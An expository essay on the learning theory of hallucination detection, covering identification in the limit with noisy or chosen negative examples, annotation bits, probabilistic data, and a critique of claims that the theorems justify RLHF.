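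Whether detection can tolerate a fixed number of wrong labels depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose each statement receives one label and at most k labels are wrong. If two candidates disagree on 2k statements or fewer, the adversary can label half of those statements according to one candidate and the other half according to the other. Each candidate then conflicts with at most k labels, so the stream is legal for both. At least one of the two candidates is not contained in the other, and no detector can judge a model whose output set is that candidate.

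If every two candidates disagree on at least 2k + 1 statements, the learner can still identify K when up to k labels are wrong. It guesses the first candidate that conflicts with at most k labels so far. K always meets this condition. Any other candidate disagrees with K on at least 2k + 1 statements, and at most k of those statements have wrong labels, so it eventually conflicts with at least k + 1 labels.

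If the number of wrong labels is finite but unknown, the learner can succeed only if every two candidates disagree on infinitely many statements. It can then score each candidate Lᵢ by adding i to the number of labels that conflict with Lᵢ, and guess the candidate with the lowest score. The score of K eventually stops growing. Only finitely many candidates have an index below that final score, and the scores of the wrong ones grow without limit, so K eventually has the lowest score.

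The following table shows whether a detector can succeed when one false statement may be missing or one label may be wrong.

| Collection | Complete, correct labels | One false statement missing | One label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℕ, and ℕ without 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| ℕ, and ℕ without one number for each number | Yes | No | No |
| Regular languages | Yes | No | No |
| ℕ, and the numbers not divisible by p for each prime p | Yes | Yes | Yes |

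The detector that works with perfect labels needs no information about which worlds are possible, but if the labeller marks one of the model's true outputs "false", the detector reports a hallucination forever. The learners above tolerate labelling errors only because they have that information.

In practice, a single fact often affects many statements. If Sydney were the capital of Australia, many true sentences about the country's government would be false, and many false ones would be true. This redundancy protects a detector against occasional labelling mistakes. It does not help if the labeller believes that Sydney is the capital, because they will mislabel all of those sentences. The detector then learns whether the model ever says anything the labeller believes to be false.

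Rechecking labels also helps only with slips. If the labeller keeps returning to every statement and makes only finitely many mistakes in total, the detector can use the latest label on each statement, because these labels are all correct once the last mistake has been corrected. The detector answers "hallucinates" whenever the latest label on one of the model's outputs is "false". This method works for any collection.

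Since the 1980s, researchers have also studied identification from faulty streams of supposedly true statements, and *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) reviews this work. Jain allowed infinitely many errors but limited their density. Mukouchi and Sato required each corrupted string to lie within a fixed distance of a true one. Both assumptions restrict the adversary in ways that a limit on the number of errors does not.

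### Choosing which false statements to show

A learner rarely needs to see every false statement, but which ones it sees matters. The survey *Negative Data in Learning Languages* (Jain and Kinber, 2007) describes several models in which the learner sees every true statement and some false ones.

Shinohara gave the learner at least n arbitrary false statements, for some fixed n, and proved that they never make a collection identifiable that was not identifiable without them, provided every candidate excludes at least n strings. A learner can supply such examples itself. It lists the first n strings of the domain that have not appeared in the stream and treats them as false. If one is true, it eventually appears, and the learner replaces it. After finitely many replacements, the list contains n false statements and stops changing.

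For example, suppose K is either the set of even numbers or the even numbers with one removed. A labeller could mark a million odd numbers "false" without helping the learner, because both candidates already exclude them. Marking the one missing even number "false" would identify K.

Motoki (1991), in *Inductive Inference from all Positive and Some Negative Data*, studied negative examples chosen to suit the target language. The learner must succeed whenever the false statements it sees include the chosen ones, regardless of which others appear. Motoki showed that choosing at most one false statement per language can make an unidentifiable collection identifiable. One example is the collection containing ℕ and every set formed by removing one number from ℕ. The learner guesses ℕ until a number is labeled "false", and then guesses ℕ without that number.

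One false statement is also enough to learn Gold's collection, which consists of ℕ and all finite sets of numbers. The learner guesses ℕ until it sees a false statement, and from then on guesses the set of true statements seen so far. Shinohara's theorem does not apply here, because no statement is false when the target is ℕ.

For every countable collection, a finite number of well-chosen false statements is enough. Let Lₘ be the first entry in the list that equals K. For each earlier candidate that strictly contains K, the labeller picks one string that is in the candidate but not in K, which gives at most m − 1 strings. The learner guesses the first candidate that agrees with the data so far. True statements eliminate the earlier candidates that lack part of K, and the chosen false statements eliminate the rest. Extra labels do not change this result if they are correct.

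A detector can then use the same finite set of false statements for every model, because it can compare any output set with the identified language. This partly answers how many negative examples detection needs. For a target at position m, m − 1 examples are enough if someone who knows the target chooses them, but no single number is enough for all collections. *Language learning with some negative information* (Jain, Case and Baliga, 1995) proved that each increase in the permitted number of chosen examples lets a computable learner identify more collections.

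They also found that two chosen examples are enough for a computable learner to identify any language whose members some program can list, provided the learner receives no other false statements. Even complete labels don't allow a computable learner to do this. Two chosen examples are enough because a teacher who knows the target can pick false statements that encode a program that lists it. When other false statements may be mixed in, the learner can't tell which ones belong to the code, so this method largely stops working.

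### Correcting the learner's guesses

In Jain and Kinber's model of negative counterexamples, whenever the learner's guess contains a false statement, the teacher shows the learner one such statement. They proved that every countable collection for which a program can answer membership queries is identifiable in this model.

Counterexamples can greatly reduce the number of times a learner changes its guess. If K is ℕ without one number, a learner that sees only true statements may have to change its guess any number of times. With counterexamples, it can guess ℕ, be shown the missing number, and change its guess once. In the collection of ℕ and its initial segments, how much the learner finds out depends on which counterexample it gets. If K is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and the learner guesses ℕ, the counterexample 1,000 leaves hundreds of segments possible, but the smallest counterexample, 6, identifies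 K.

Jain and Kinber's *Learning Languages from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples* lets the teacher respond after a finite delay, and according to their later survey, such delays do not reduce what can be learned. A person could therefore check the learner's guess one statement at a time and respond only when they find a falsehood. This takes the same skill as labelling, but the person can ignore every statement outside the guess.

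Jain and Kinber also show that a plain "no" can replace the counterexample. The teacher then only has to say whether the learner's guess is contained in K, which is the same question a hallucination detector has to answer about a model. The proof that detection implies identification used a detector to answer this question for one candidate after another. A teacher who can answer it for any set doesn't need a detector, because they can already judge every model.

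The survey also reports that counterexamples sometimes cannot replace full labels. By the theorem above, this can happen only for collections in which no single program answers all the membership queries, so it does not affect the setting of Karbasi and colleagues.

### Examples of harmful statements

A developer might have examples of what a model should say and separate examples of what it must not say. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) models this situation with two unknown languages, a target K and a harmful language H. The stream enumerates both and labels each string as coming from K or H. The two languages may overlap, so a string labeled K can later appear with the label H. The learner has to identify the safe language, which contains the strings in K that are not in H.

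They prove that this is impossible for some pairs of collections. In their proof, K is the set of all integers. H contains 0 and all positive even numbers, and it may also contain either all the negative numbers or only those from −1 down to some limit. The adversary shows no negative number as harmful until the learner guesses that all of them are safe. It then shows −1 as harmful and waits until the learner guesses that every number from −2 down is safe, then shows −2 as harmful, and so on. If the learner fails to make the expected guess at some stage, the adversary shows no more negative numbers as harmful, and the learner never identifies the safe language. Otherwise every negative number is harmful, and the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely often.

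The difficulty in this proof is that positive examples never give the learner lasting confirmation that a number is safe. Seeing −3 as a member of K, for example, does not establish that −3 is safe. The paper attributes this result mainly to missing negative examples, because some strings might belong to neither language. But K contains every integer in this proof, so every unsafe number eventually appears with the label "harmful".

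Anastasopoulos and colleagues also conclude that giving a learner only some of the negative examples does not increase its power. This is true when the examples are arbitrary, as in Shinohara's work, but not when they are chosen, as in Motoki's.

Their theorem still allows a detector to find harmful outputs. The detector can answer "produces nothing harmful" until one of the model's outputs appears with the label "harmful", then change its answer permanently. Since every member of H appears, this works for any two collections, even when the safe language cannot be identified.

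The paper also studies safe generation, in which an algorithm must produce new safe strings, or a special symbol if there are only finitely many or none. It argues that this is at least as hard as identification, because a safe generator could reveal which candidates contain which others, and a learner could then pick the smallest one that fits the examples. This argument has a gap, because a learner with unlimited computing power can already compare known languages, and Gold's theorem still applies to it. If K is ℕ and the numbers arrive slowly enough, the learner is always considering some candidate that lacks an unseen number, so it never returns to ℕ.

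A separate proof in the paper shows that safe generation can be impossible. In that proof, the adversary repeatedly makes it look as if infinitely many safe strings exist, but in the end none do. Safe generation is always possible if every possible K has infinitely many members outside every possible H. The generator then uses one candidate that eventually lies inside K and another that eventually contains H, and outputs strings in the first but not the second.

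### Pairs with one true statement

A person can sometimes tell that two statements can't both be right, but not which one is wrong. Li and colleagues study streams of unordered pairs in which exactly one statement is true. Every true statement must appear in some pair, but false ones may be missing. If the true statement in each pair were labeled, the learner would get a positive and a negative example from every pair. Without those labels, correct pairs are less useful than true statements alone.

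Suppose Australia's capital is Canberra in one possible world and Sydney in another, and the two worlds agree on arithmetic. The pairs "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney", and "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", are legal in both worlds. A stream of such pairs therefore never reveals the capital, although a single true statement about it would.

Li and colleagues prove that a collection is identifiable from correct pairs exactly when it meets two conditions. It must be identifiable from true statements, and any two candidates, neither of which contains the other, must share at least one string and together cover the whole domain. (They exclude candidates that contain nothing or everything, because these have no legal pairs.) The second condition is very demanding. If "2 + 2 = 5" is false in every possible world, no two worlds can cover the domain, so any two worlds that each contain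 a truth the other lacks are indistinguishable. For the same reason, a detector can't judge a model that states exactly the truths of one of them.

When the data contain errors, however, pairs can be better than true statements. Suppose K is ℕ without one number, and ℕ itself is not a candidate. A single wrong example in a stream of supposedly true numbers can hide which number is missing. In the pair model, if 5 is missing, every correct pair contains 5, because it is the only false statement, and a wrong pair does not. For each number, the learner counts the pairs that lack it. The count for 5 stops growing after the last error, while the count for every other number grows forever. The learner can therefore handle any finite number of wrong pairs without knowing how many there are.

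The threshold 2k + 1 also applies to other collections when up to k pairs may be wrong. If neither of two candidates contains the other, they must together cover the domain and share at least 2k + 1 strings. Each tell-tale must also contain, for every smaller candidate, at least 2k + 1 strings that the candidate lacks. But if the permitted number of errors grows without limit as the stream continues, even as slowly as log log n, the adversary can make any two candidates indistinguishable.

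### One bit per true statement

Another line of work keeps only true statements in the stream but adds notes to them. It is motivated by training data such as commented computer code and worked solutions to mathematical problems. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026) describes two earlier versions of this idea. In one, by Peng and colleagues, each string comes with the steps of a machine that recognises the language. In the other, by Bhattamishra and colleagues, the notes mark whether each prefix of a string is itself in the language and list which symbols could come next. These notes can include explicit negative examples, because a prefix of a true string may be outside the language.

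Charikar and colleagues use much shorter notes. They give each prefix of a string one of a few colours, by a rule that depends on the target language. For an alphabet of k symbols, k + 1 colours make every countable collection of languages identifiable. With more colours, the learner can also tolerate limited corruption in the notes.

In their July 2026 paper on globally consistent colourings, Charikar and colleagues reduce the notes to a single bit at the end of each string, which they represent as red or blue. This bit is enough for every countable collection of infinite languages. If some of the languages are finite, three colours are enough.

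For each pair of candidates L and L′ with L strictly contained in L′, the construction picks a string in L longer than any picked before. This string is red if the target is L and blue if the target is L′. All other strings are blue. The learner guesses the first candidate that contains every string so far and agrees with every colour. If a candidate listed before the target K lacks part of K, it is ruled out when a missing string appears. If it strictly contains K, it is ruled out when the string picked for K and that candidate appears in red. From some step onward, the learner therefore guesses K.

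In the collection with one missing number, the string picked for ℕ without i can be i + 1. Part of the colouring then looks like this.

| Target language | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℕ | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| ℕ without 12 | Blue | Never appears | Red | Blue |
| ℕ without 13 | Blue | Blue | Never appears | Red |

The learner guesses ℕ until it sees a red number, and then guesses ℕ without the number just before the red one. The adversary can delay showing 13 but must eventually show it, and the learner can then tell from its colour that 12 is false.

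A learner that identifies the target can also check a model against it, so these bits make hallucination detection possible for every countable collection of infinite languages, even though no false statement appears in the stream. Karbasi and colleagues' claim that explicit feedback, particularly negative examples, is "fundamentally necessary" for detection is wrong if taken literally. Their own theorem gives exceptions, since identifiable collections need no feedback, and the colouring result adds others, such as the collection of infinite regular languages.

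### What the annotator must know

Assigning the colours still requires knowing what is false. To colour 13 red, the annotator has to know that 12 is false, and could therefore label 12 "false" instead.

In the general construction, the annotator must know much more. The colour of a string depends on which candidate is the target and which other candidates contain it. An expert who can judge any single statement may be unable to supply the colour, because any finite number of such judgements may leave the target language undetermined.

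A small change to the construction removes this difficulty. Before the game starts, the annotator and the learner agree on partners for certain strings. For every candidate L and every string y in the domain, they pick a string x in L that they have not used before and make y the partner of x. L is infinite, so an unused x always exists. When a true statement with a partner appears, the annotator adds one bit to say whether the partner is true. Whatever the target is, every string in the domain is the partner of some true statement, so the learner eventually receives a complete labelled enumeration of the domain.

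This scheme still depends on knowing the collection in advance. Charikar and colleagues prove that a single colouring rule can work for all countable collections of infinite languages, so that a language's colours do not depend on the other languages in the collection. But their proof only shows that such a rule exists. They also prove that no Borel map with finitely many colours can do this. Borel maps include essentially every rule one could define explicitly, so an annotator could not in practice follow a rule that works for every such collection.

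A note is useful only if it depends on which other statements are true. If it depended only on the statement it is attached to, the learner could add it without help, and the collection would be no easier to identify. Comments and worked solutions may meet this requirement to some extent. For example, a reader can learn something about odd numbers from a comment that a formula holds only for even numbers, even though the comment lists no false equations.

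## When examples are drawn at random

The proof that detectors fail relies on an adversary that withholds true statements for as long as it likes. Nobody arranges training data this way. A common alternative assumes that each example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Karbasi and colleagues write that their results carry over to random data, using techniques that Kalavasis and colleagues used for generation. Their claim holds if the distribution can be any that gives every true statement a positive probability and every false statement none, but it fails once the detector knows enough about the distribution.

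### When the distribution can be anything

Kalavasis and colleagues call a distribution *valid* for K if the strings with positive probability are exactly the members of K. With probability 1, endless draws from a valid distribution include every member of K, so they form an enumeration. Any detector that works on every enumeration therefore works on random data too.

For identifiable collections, Kalavasis and colleagues also found a learner whose chance of naming the wrong language falls almost exponentially with the number of draws. How fast it falls depends on the distribution. Suppose K is the multiples of 6 and a learner guesses the multiples of the smallest number seen so far. If 6 has probability 1%, the guess after 1,000 draws is wrong about 0.004% of the time. If 6 has probability one in a million, it is wrong 99.9% of the time.

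Random examples do not help when a collection is not identifiable. Dana Angluin proved in 1988 that, for any such collection, every learner fails with probability at least 1/3 on some valid distribution. This is because the adversary still chooses the distribution and can make a true statement very rare instead of withholding it.

A similar argument shows that no detector works for the collection that contains ℕ and every set formed by removing one number from ℕ. The model under test produces every number. Suppose some detector succeeds with probability 1 on every valid distribution. Start with the distribution that gives each number n probability 2⁻ⁿ, and change it as follows.

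1. Remove one number, say 5, and give its probability to the number 1. The model now hallucinates, so after some number of draws t₁ the detector answers "hallucinates" with probability at least 90%.
2. Put 5 back, with a probability so small that it will almost certainly not appear in the first t₁ draws. The detector's answer at step t₁ hardly changes.
3. Choose a larger number that is also very unlikely to appear in the first t₁ draws. Remove it, find a later step t₂ at which the detector answers "hallucinates" with probability at least 90%, and put the number back with a tiny probability. Continue in this way forever.

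In the final distribution, every number has a positive probability, so K is ℕ and the model does not hallucinate. If the changes are small enough, the detector still outputs "hallucinates" with probability at least 80% at each of the steps t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being wrong infinitely often. The same construction shows that no detector can guarantee more than a 50% chance of success on this model, which a detector can match by tossing a coin once and repeating the result forever.

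Angluin's theorem left open whether a learner could make only correct guesses from some step onward while switching between different names for K. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that it cannot. With probability at least 1/3, the learner names wrong languages infinitely often. They also proved that the chance of a wrong guess does not shrink to zero as the data grow. If that chance settled below one half, a learner could split its data into batches and take a majority vote. Its chance of error would then fall so fast that the errors would eventually stop, contradicting the first result.

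The equivalence between detection and identification also holds for random data. The learner built from a detector runs one copy of the detector for each candidate. There are countably many candidates, so if each copy succeeds with probability 1, then with probability 1 all of them do. A detector for random data would therefore give a learner for random data, and Angluin showed that no such learner exists for collections that are not identifiable.

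### When absence becomes evidence

Now suppose each number n has probability 2⁻ⁿ when K is ℕ, the others keep the same relative probabilities when a number is missing from K, and the detector is given this information. If 3 is true, its probability is at least 1/8, so the chance that it is absent from 100 draws is at most (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. If 3 has not appeared by then, it is almost certainly false. The detector can't yet rule out 20 if it has not appeared, because 20 would probably be absent even if it were true.

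A detector can use this by giving each number n a deadline of n × 2ⁿ draws. At each step, the detector outputs "hallucinates" if the model can produce some number that has passed its deadline without appearing, and "does not hallucinate" otherwise.

| Number | Probability if K is ℕ | Deadline (draws) | Chance that it misses the deadline although true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 24 | 1 in 25 |
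| 5 | 1/32 | 160 | 1 in 160 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 10,240 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 20,971,520 | 1 in 485 million |

If the model produces a false number, that number never appears, and the detector reports a hallucination at every step after the deadline. A true number n misses its deadline with probability at most e⁻ⁿ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many true numbers miss their deadlines. Each of these appears later, and the false alarms stop once they all have. The detector therefore succeeds with probability 1. Making every deadline ten times longer reduces the chance of ever raising a false alarm to less than 1 in 20,000.

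This detector uses neither labels nor the collection. It works for any set K of numbers, provided each number n in K is drawn with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ. That lower bound replaces the negative examples because it limits how long a number in K can plausibly go undrawn.

Learning theorists have used such bounds for decades. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, gave a learner for cases in which a program can compute a lower bound on the probability of each string in each candidate language. They also treated cases in which the probabilities never increase along a known list of strings, where the learner needs no numerical bounds. For example, if 3 is at least as likely as 4 whenever both are true, then when 3 is true, the chance of seeing 4 appear 50 times before 3 appears is at most 2⁻⁵⁰.

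Clark and Lappin (2009), in *Another Look at Indirect Negative Evidence*, showed that positive data can replace a limited number of membership queries when the probabilities of grammatical strings have lower bounds. Their model also allows some ungrammatical strings in the data. In the detection game, the detector is not allowed to query K, but it can use the deadlines to approximate the answers to those queries.

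The detector can fail if its lower bound is wrong. In the construction that defeats every detector, infinitely many true numbers are far rarer than 2⁻ⁿ, so they keep failing to appear by their deadlines. Real text also has many rare truths, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If a large and accurate collection of documents never mentions one of these birthdays, that is no evidence against any particular date. Absence is more informative for common topics. For example, if the documents often mention Australia's capital and never give it as Sydney, that is good evidence that Sydney is not the capital.

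### When the possible distributions form a list

Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, gave an early positive result of this kind. He considered grammars that attach a probability to each of their rules, so that each grammar defines a distribution over strings. The learner starts with a prior probability for each grammar, usually higher for simpler ones. After seeing a sample, it guesses the grammar with the highest value of

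(prior probability of the grammar) × (probability of the sample under the grammar).

One of Horning's examples shows how this avoids over-generalisation. The sample consists of ten strings of the letters *a* and *b*, with 32 letters in total, and every string contains an even number of *a*'s. One grammar generates all strings of *a*'s and *b*'s, and another generates only those with an even number of *a*'s. The general grammar is shorter, so its prior probability is 256 times as high. But it spreads its probability over more strings. It gives the sample a probability of (1/4)³², compared with (1/3)³² under the narrower grammar, which is about 10,000 times as much. Overall, the narrower grammar comes out about 39 times as probable. (Horning's rounding gives 44.)

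The general grammar lost because it assigned probability to strings that did not appear, even though no string contradicted it. Horning proved that as the sample grows, the chance that the learner guesses anything other than the best grammar falls to zero. A poor choice of prior can delay this but not prevent it, as long as every grammar has a positive prior. Horning called the requirement that successive strings be independent "the really strong condition", although he noted that, in the limit, it is enough for the strings' frequencies to converge properly. Web pages that copy one another are not independent draws.

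Horning's result is a case of a more general fact. If the possible distributions form a countable list that the learner knows, it can identify the true one with probability 1. At step t, the learner guesses the first distribution on the list whose probabilities for the first t strings of the domain all lie within t^(−1/4) of the observed frequencies. With probability 1, the true distribution fails this test only finitely often. Every other distribution differs from it on some string, so from some step on it always fails. Identifying the distribution also gives the learner K, which a detector can use to check any model.

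This does not contradict Angluin's theorem, because the valid distributions are too numerous to list. The distributions that a program can compute can be listed, and a detector without computational limits could go through the list. Kalavasis and colleagues report that Angluin's result still holds for these computable distributions if the learner is a program too. When a detector is a program, another program can carry out the construction that defeats it, so the resulting distribution is computable.

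Karbasi and colleagues place no computational limits on detectors. If a computable process generates the examples by independent draws, a detector without such limits exists for every collection. So for random data, their impossibility result holds only if detectors must be programs or the data come from a source that no program could simulate.

Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, studied an unlimited learner of this kind. They assume that the text comes from a computable process combined with random factors, such as coin tosses, but not that the sentences are independent. Their learner predicts the next word by giving more weight to shorter programs that reproduce the text so far. Let Δⱼ be the expected probability that it gives to ungrammatical continuations at word j. Then

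Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + … ≤ K(μ) / log₂ e ≈ 0.69 K(μ),

where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true distribution μ. (It has nothing to do with the target language K.) If that program is a million bits long, the learner makes at most about 690,000 ungrammatical predictions on average, however long the text continues.

The proof treats prediction as compression. A learner that assigns probability to impossible words must use longer codes for the words that do occur. The extra length totals at most K(μ) bits, because the learner's predictions give weight 2^(−K(μ)) to the true program.

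The bound covers only what the learner is likely to predict. The learner may still disagree with the true grammar about infinitely many sentences, as long as those sentences are rare enough. Chater and Vitányi also stress that no computer can run their learner, and that the result holds only for unlimited amounts of text.

### The dispute over how children learn

Children hear many correct sentences but few corrections, and according to Chater and Vitányi, they seem unwilling to use the corrections they do get. Many linguists, often citing Gold's theorem, have concluded that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, because otherwise nothing would stop them from adopting a grammar that is too general. According to Pearl (2021), the underlying claim, known as the poverty of the stimulus, is that the data are ambiguous in ways that cannot be resolved.

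Chater and Vitányi object that the model of learning determines whether the ambiguity can be resolved. They quote a textbook's argument that a rule for excluding sentences must be innate, since only negative examples could teach it. Their learner acquires such rules from positive examples alone. In practice, they say, a child who hears "went" many times but never "goed" might conclude that "goed" is wrong, given that most verbs have one past tense. This assumption can fail, as with "dived" and "dove", but it is usually a good guide.

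Others doubt that learners gain much in practice from noticing what is absent. Faculty of Language's *Indirect negative evidence* (2016), a blog post about a paper by the linguist Charles Yang, reports his view that such evidence is "largely toothless" for children. One reason the post gives is that, in work on how languages stress words, very few of the possible grammars turned out to be nested inside one another. But this also weakens the argument from Gold's theorem, which applies only when some candidates are nested.

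Sets of true statements might not be nested either. Suppose the domain contains a denial of every statement, and exactly one of the two is true in each possible world. Then no world's set of truths can strictly contain another's. If one did, any extra statement in the larger set would be false in the other world, so its denial would be true there. The larger set would then contain both the statement and its denial, which contradicts the assumption. Each true denial labels a statement as false, and detection is possible for every countable collection. But the stream would have to include every true denial, and few texts contain, for example, all the dates on which someone was not born.

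Several mistakes from the child-language debate can recur with the detection theorem.

- The absence of corrections is not the absence of information about what is false. A lower bound on probabilities can supply that information, which makes it another exception to Karbasi and colleagues' claim that explicit feedback is necessary.
- Failure on some stream, or on some distribution, does not imply failure on the data that actually occur, as Johnson argued about children.
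- Gold's standard of success is exact. Chater and Vitányi point out that two native speakers probably disagree about infinitely many sentences, yet both know English. The detection theorem is just as strict about a single rare falsehood.

Correcting these mistakes does not show that detection from true statements is practical. Chater and Vitányi make the same reservation about their result on children, which shows that the information is in the data but not that a child can extract it.

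### Learning from a finite number of true examples

In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) ask how many true examples a learner needs to produce a model that rarely hallucinates. They define a model's *hallucination rate* as the probability that a random output is false. The examples are drawn independently from a distribution that produces only true statements but need not cover all of K.

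The first result is negative. Suppose a learner must choose between two given models, one of which never hallucinates. For any number of examples, there is a case in which the learner has more than a one in three chance of choosing a model whose outputs are all false.

In the construction, the possible statements are the points of a line divided into two halves. In one case, every point in the left half is true, along with a large but finite number of scattered points in the right half. In the other case, the halves are reversed. The first model produces random points from the left half, and the second does the same from the right half. The examples come equally often from each half. If there are far more than n² scattered points, the n examples will probably contain no repeats, and the data will look the same in both cases.

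This is also a negative result about detection, because someone who could tell from the n examples which model hallucinates could make the right choice. So without assumptions about K, a fixed number of true examples may not be enough to distinguish a hallucination rate of zero from one of 100%.

The second result is positive, and it restricts the possible sets of true statements. It uses the *VC dimension* of a collection, which is the largest number d of statements for which every combination of true and false occurs in some candidate. If d is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner can achieve a hallucination rate below ε from a number of examples of order

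(d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The examples need no labels. The learner keeps every candidate that contains all the examples. It then chooses the most informative distribution that assigns probability at most ε to statements outside each remaining candidate. "Most informative" can mean, for example, that the distribution puts as much probability as possible on statements outside the training data. With high probability, the distribution that generated the examples meets the condition, so the learner's model is at least as informative as that distribution. Wu and colleagues also proved that for some collections, this requires at least on the order of d/ε examples. Their method is not computationally efficient.

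The collection with one missing number has a VC dimension of 1, because no candidate excludes two numbers. A learner can therefore produce a model with a low hallucination rate from few examples, although no detector for this collection succeeds on every valid distribution. For example, a model that picks at random from 1,000 numbers that have not yet appeared has a hallucination rate of at most 0.1%, because at most one of those numbers is false.

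How much the restriction helps depends on d. The regular languages have infinite VC dimension because they include every finite set, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. According to Chater and Vitányi, the same is true of almost any interesting class of languages. Wu and colleagues suggest letting a neural network define the set of true statements, which can make d finite. But if d were a billion and ε were 1%, d/ε alone would be 100 billion examples.

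Even with a finite collection, exact identification can require a lot of memory. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) studies languages that small finite automata recognise. A generator can avoid hallucinations with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the automata, if it may leave out many true strings, but exact identification needs exponential memory. The exponential bound does not transfer directly to detectors, because the learner built from a detector runs many copies of the detector at once.

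### Detecting a rate of hallucination

An easier task, which Karbasi and colleagues leave open, is to determine only whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold c > 0.

With labels, detecting hallucination is a routine sampling problem in which someone checks outputs drawn at random from the model. If 0.1% of outputs are false, 3,000 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one false output. If one in a million is false, the same chance requires about 3 million checks. These figures hold for any K and any model.

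However, finding one error does not show that the rate exceeds 0.1%. A model with a rate of 0.05% also produces at least one error in 3,000 checks about 78% of the time. Telling the two rates apart requires counting errors in a larger sample. In 100,000 checks, the expected number of errors is 100 at a rate of 0.1% and 50 at a rate of 0.05%, and a cut-off at 75 identifies the right rate more than 99% of the time.

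Without labels, the answer depends on what "density" means. Suppose it means the hallucination rate, and the detector can look up the probability the model assigns to any statement. The detector adds up these probabilities for the distinct true statements seen so far. It outputs "above c" until the total reaches 1 − c, and "not above c" from then on.

Let r be the model's true hallucination rate. As the stream covers K, the total rises towards 1 − r. If r is below c, the total eventually passes 1 − c, and the detector switches to the right answer. If r is above c, the total never reaches 1 − c, and the detector is right throughout. The rule works for every collection and every enumeration, including adversarial ones. It can fail only if r equals c. The original detection problem is the case c = 0, in which every truthful model has r = c.

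This rule has the same practical weakness as the look-up rule for finite output sets. With c = 1%, a model passes only when statements already in the data make up 99% of its output. A model that mostly writes new sentences would fail for an extremely long time, however truthful it was.

Density can also mean a share of the strings themselves, as in Kleinberg and Wei's measure of coverage, from which Karbasi and colleagues took the idea of a threshold. Panigrahi and colleagues study a related measure for generators that must not repeat an output, so the error rate is the share of distinct outputs that are false. When density is defined by counting strings, detection from true statements can again be impossible. For example, suppose a collection contains ℕ and, for each i, the set of all even numbers together with the numbers from 1 to i, and the model produces every number. In the long run,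 half of its outputs are false if K is one of the smaller sets, and none are false if K is ℕ.

The adversary can then work in phases, as in Gold's proof, moving to a larger i each time the detector reports that the density is above 25%. The detector either fails on one of the smaller sets or gives this wrong answer infinitely often when K is ℕ.

A detector that knows the collection can find a range for the hallucination rate from a finite number of examples. It computes the rate the model would have under each candidate that still fits the data, and the true rate must be one of these values. In the collection with one missing number, a model that chooses at random from the numbers 1 to 1,000 has a rate of either 0 or 0.1%, whatever the data.

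The range can also be too wide to be useful. In an example from Wu and colleagues, two candidates contain 100 statements each and share only one. If every example is that shared statement, both candidates always fit. A model that chooses at random from the first candidate's statements then has a hallucination rate of 0% if the first candidate is correct and 99% if the second is, and more examples of the same kind will not narrow the range.

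## The argument from the theorems to human feedback

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their theorems support reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers.

1. A detector that sees only true statements fails for most collections of languages.
2. A detector that also sees false statements, labelled as false, can succeed for every countable collection.
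3. RLHF supplies false statements labelled as false.
4. The theorems therefore support RLHF.

In its strongest wording, the paper calls expert feedback, particularly negative examples, "critical and fundamentally necessary" for automated detection. It adds that the results help explain why methods such as RLHF have proven "indispensable" in practice.

The first two premises are theorems, apart from the vague word "most". They do not imply that labels are necessary, because other information can also make detection possible, such as a suitable bit attached to each true statement or a known lower bound on its probability. The weaker conclusion that labels are one good way around a real obstacle, and that RLHF supplies them, could still hold, depending on what real training data and feedback contain.

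### What web text contains

A language model first learns from web pages, books and other documents, which mix true and false statements. A detector built from the same text faces a different and in some ways harder problem than the one in the impossibility theorem. In the theorem, all the examples are true, so a statement's appearance shows that it is true. Mixed text also contains false statements, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney." If every statement eventually appeared and nothing distinguished the true ones, the stream of examples could be the same whichever statements were true, and it would contain no information about K.

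Karbasi and colleagues could reply that if clean data are not enough, mixed data are not enough either. That is right if the text contains no clues about which statements are false, but web text contains many corrections, such as fact-checking pages that quote a claim and reject it, or textbooks that list common errors. A model learns from these negative examples before any rater sees its answers, so its errors do not show what happens without negative examples.

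Some of these corrections are wrong, and a small set of reliable labels could help a detector decide which sources to trust. That would be a good reason to consult experts, but it does not follow from the theorems.

### What preference comparisons reveal

In the standard form of RLHF, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. They usually assume that

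P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

where r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Only the difference between two scores affects the prediction. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so no particular score marks the boundary between true and false.

A rater who picks one of two false answers has labelled neither as false. If one answer gives Australia's capital as Sydney and the other as Melbourne, the rater may choose the one that reads better.

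Comparisons can be uninformative even if the rater never makes a mistake. Take Gold's collection of ℕ and the segments {1, 2, …, n}. Suppose the rater always prefers a true number to a false one, and prefers the smaller number when both are true or both are false. If the target K is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, the rater prefers 3 to 4 because it is smaller, 4 to 8 because 8 is false, and 8 to 9 because it is smaller. The smaller number wins every comparison whichever target in the collection is chosen, so even a complete record of comparisons contains no information about K. No detector works for this collection from true statements alone, so none works when it is given the comparisons as well.

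The best reply is that raters can do more than choose a winner. If the rater declares a tie whenever two statements are both true or both false, a single known truth is enough to label every other statement, since true statements tie with it and false ones lose to it. Raters can also mark errors directly. Such feedback does supply what the theorem requires, but a developer could collect the same labels and build a detector from them without any reinforcement learning.

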